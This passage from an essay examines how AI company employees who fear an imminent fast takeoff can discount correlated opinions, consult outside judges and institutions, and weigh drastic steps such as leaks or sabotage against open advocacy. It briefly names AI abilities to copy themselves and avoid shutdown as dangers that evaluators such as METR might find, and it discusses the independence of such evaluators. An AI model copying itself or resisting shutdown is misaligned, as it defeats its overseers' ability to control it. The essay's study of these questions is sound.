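Another commenter on Clarke's post remembers more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI would soon pass some threshold. Their reason was that smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter talked to a couple of these trusted people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. About a year later Hassabis turned out to be right, but the dozen opinions had added little to his.

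Tracing beliefs in this way corrects correlation neglect. In experiments by Enke and Zimmermann, people corrected for shared sources much better once something drew their attention to the overlap. But tracing takes time, and people don't always know or say where their views came from. It also can't show whether the source is right, so an employee who finds that everyone relies on one report still has to assess that report.

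### Ask outside judges

Outside judges can correct errors that insiders share, and their opinions deserve weight according to how competent and independent the judges are. The hard part is consulting them without revealing secrets.

*Launching Third Opinion* describes a free service for employees of AI companies who aren't sure whether something they have seen is a problem. Employees send in a question anonymously, leaving out confidential information, and help choose the experts who will answer it. If there is time, the experts can go through a Delphi round, in which they see each other's answers and revise their own. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) now offers the service. In its hypothetical example, an employee called Tom is worried because his company doesn't publish its safety tests. He asks whether a company like his should, and the experts answer without ever learning which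 company he means.

An employee who fears an imminent takeoff could ask experts what a company would see internally if one were months away, then compare their answers with what the employee has seen. The experts can't check the employee's evidence this way, but they can say what evidence to look for. The employee should choose the experts before learning their views, because otherwise it would be easy to pick people who will agree.

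It is hard to find a judge who is both competent and independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise in frontier models and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic has given a team from METR access similar to an employee's. But Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough to be a real check, citing METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. These ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong, but they do mean an employee should ask where potential judges get their ideas, as well as who employs them.

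### Work with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and what evidence would change their minds. This can reveal misunderstandings and hidden assumptions, but it rarely produces agreement about AI risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side moved the other much. The eight-week collaboration in 2023 narrowed the gap only slightly, and argument wasn't the only cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates gave as a reason that policymakers and the public had started paying attention after GPT-4.

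Scientists in other fields report more success. When *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

The best question the 2023 participants found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. Still, *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments on a popular podcast, finds that people disagree about AI risk mostly because they have different forecasts and ideas of cause and effect, rather than different morals, so evidence should eventually help reduce the disagreement.

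Eight weeks is a long time for someone who expects a takeoff within months. A quicker version is for that person and one well-informed sceptic to each write down what they expect to happen over the next month.

### Leave the decision to a wider group

The last rule is to let institutions decide, especially ones that include people outside the community. This takes the decision away from the most optimistic person and from a group that may share a mistake. The drawbacks are delay and the risk that the institution is biased. Bostrom and colleagues also note that national laws can't solve an international problem, because the country that most favors the step will tend to allow it.

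Armstrong thinks institutions already handle many cases that look dangerous in theory. A single city could probably afford to cool the planet with sulfates, but Armstrong doubts that one would, because countries have learned to negotiate about such things. Markets encourage people to pursue ideas most others consider worthless, since society gains from the few that succeed.

Institutions built for ordinary risks can fail on extreme ones. Armstrong's example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When critics objected, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, who were likely to share their errors. Leaded petrol became a disaster partly because governments in the 1920s had no good way to catch pollution.

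Armstrong concludes that if nobody will catch a mistake, the person who might make it has to be more careful. An employee might conclude almost the opposite, that someone has to act alone because institutions aren't ready for AI.

Employees who want an institution to decide need a way to reach one. When Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* appeared, OpenAI's reporting channel ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. AIWI helps employees find independent lawyers who can explain their rights and risks. It has also collected cases of insiders who spoke up, including one whose reports to American regulators contributed to the recall of 2 million vehicles. These selected cases don't show how often speaking up works, but an employee who reports to a regulator leaves the decision to people who can check the evidence before acting.

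### A worked decision

An employee believes that a fast takeoff is months away and that a drastic, irreversible step would help. Nine out of ten trusted colleagues agree. As in the earlier example, the step is worth +4 if the takeoff is about to begin and −2 if not, so the employee should take it only if the chance that the takeoff is about to begin is above one in three.

Suppose the chance of a takeoff was one in six (odds of 1 to 5) before anyone gave an opinion, and that a competent judge is right three times in four. Each judge's opinion multiplies the odds by 3 if they expect a takeoff and divides them by 3 if they don't. The calculation leaves out the employee's own opinion because it comes from the same reading as everyone else's.

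| What the employee takes into account | Odds of an imminent takeoff | Probability | Expected value of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's opinion | 1 to 5 | 17% | −1.0 |
| Nine colleagues agree and one disagrees, all counted separately | 1,312 to 1 | 99.9% | +4.0 |
| All ten colleagues relied on the same two reports | 9 to 5 | 64% | +1.9 |
| Two informed outsiders also disagree | 1 to 5 | 17% | −1.0 |

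In the second row, the colleagues count as ten separate pieces of evidence. The employee then asks where their views came from and finds that all ten relied on two reports, both of which predict a takeoff. If each report is as reliable as one judge, the odds are 9 to 5. The probability falls from near certainty to 64%, which is still enough to justify the step.

Two outsiders who worked from different evidence then say that no takeoff is imminent. If the outsiders are as reliable as the reports, their judgments offset the reports, and the step now looks harmful.

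This result depends on several assumptions:

- If both reports use the same data, they count as one, and the probability is only 38% even before the outsiders speak.
- If the outsiders share a source with each other, they also count as one. The probability then falls from 64% to 38%, and the step still looks slightly worthwhile.
- If the outsiders are right only 60% of the time, the probability falls to 44%.
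- If the step would be worth +1 in a fast takeoff instead of +4, it needs a probability above two in three, so 64% isn't enough.

The last point is easy to miss, because people who agree about takeoff may not have thought much about the step. If the nine colleagues could have taken the step themselves but haven't, the employee should ask them why.

Counting the colleagues separately would also have made consulting the outsiders seem pointless, since the probability would have stayed above 99% even if both disagreed. At 64%, there is about a 24% chance that both outsiders will disagree and stop a harmful step. Consulting them is then worthwhile if the risk of losing the opportunity in the meantime is below about 10%. If the takeoff is equally likely to begin in any week of the next six months, a two-week delay carries a risk of about 8%, but a month's delay would be too long.

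### Are outsiders qualified to object?

Insiders have often seen confidential evidence that outsiders haven't, which can justify giving an outsider's view less weight. But that evidence doesn't always settle the matter. After assessing Anthropic, METR reported that much of the evidence the company had redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were still quite uncertain. An employee who relies on secret evidence should also check that it really is their reason. In the worked example, ten people with access to company secrets had relied on two reports.

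Outsiders may also have thought less about the question, so an employee can choose people who have studied it or are willing to. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, while the worried participants spent a median of 31. The worried participants had probably done more of their thinking beforehand, but lack of effort doesn't explain why the sceptics disagreed.

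A more serious problem is that outsiders may lean towards inaction, as they did when they underestimated AI progress. Suppose an outsider says "no takeoff" 95% of the time when none is coming, and 60% of the time when one is. If two such outsiders disagreed with the employee, the probability of a takeoff would fall only from 64% to 42%. If the employee consulted just one and that outsider agreed, it would rise to 94%. An employee who knows a cautious but fair-minded sceptic therefore has good reason to consult them, since their agreement would be strong evidence.

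### Does history favour mavericks?

David Hornbein argues in *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* that these rules would have prevented a lot of progress. His examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who promoted handwashing in hospitals; Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery; and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. People already face strong pressure to conform, and Hornbein thinks a general principle of conformity would add to it. He would rather hear arguments about the specific harm an action might do.

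Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle might have done harm in the past. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so deferring to an imagined vote among those people would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a vote including outsiders might have supported him.

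They also suggest that people remember successful mavericks better than unsuccessful ones. Fewer people admire Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and thought they could do little harm. The rabbits became the country's most reviled pest.

Bostrom and colleagues also reply that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority, so the curse partly corrected that mistake. They recognise that if people still defer too much, removing the curse could make things worse. They think the bias towards conformity has weakened in science, while Hornbein thinks it is still strong. Both could be right about AI companies, where an employee may fear the employer but also want the approval of friends who expect a takeoff.

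Hornbein's examples are weaker support for a leak than they first appear. Tubman and Schindler opposed people who didn't share their aims, whereas the curse concerns well-meaning people who disagree about what will help. Hospitals could try handwashing and stop if it didn't work. Stanislav Petrov, another of Hornbein's heroes, is the Soviet officer admired for judging a 1983 warning of American missiles to be a false alarm instead of treating it as proof of an attack.

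The guru example in the comments on Hornbein's post, where most people follow one authority, is a better objection to simple majority voting. Counting independent sources rather than people solves this problem, and it can support the case for acting alone as well as weaken it. If nine colleagues oppose a leak because of one lawyer's memo, their opposition should count for about as much as the memo.

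### Acting on a discounted belief

After hearing from the outsiders, the employee in the worked example should put the chance of an imminent takeoff at 17%. That is too low for the drastic step but far too high to ignore. A step is worthwhile if the probability exceeds

harm if wrong / (harm if wrong + benefit if right)

The required probability for the leak is 2/6, or one in three. Suppose campaigning openly for a law on reporting automated AI research would be worth +1 if a takeoff is coming and −0.1 if not. The required probability is then only 9%, so the employee should campaign.

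Open advocacy also needs less outside support beforehand because it can't achieve much unless it convinces other people. They can spot a mistake before it does harm, which they often can't do with a leak or an act of sabotage. The exception is advocacy that reveals dangerous information, since nobody can take that back.

Reversible steps also need less support, but they still need some. Bostrom and colleagues point out that undoing a mistake uses up resources, that the damage may happen before anyone notices, and that people who disagree may keep undoing each other's work. An employee who secretly switches off a training run may cause many of these problems, even if the company can restart it the next day, while one who takes unpaid leave to study the question risks few of them.

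The employee can also decide in advance what would justify reconsidering the drastic step. A third, equally reliable report that predicted a takeoff from separate data would raise the probability from 17% to 38%. That is just above the threshold, so it would be worth asking one of the outsiders to check whether the data are separate.
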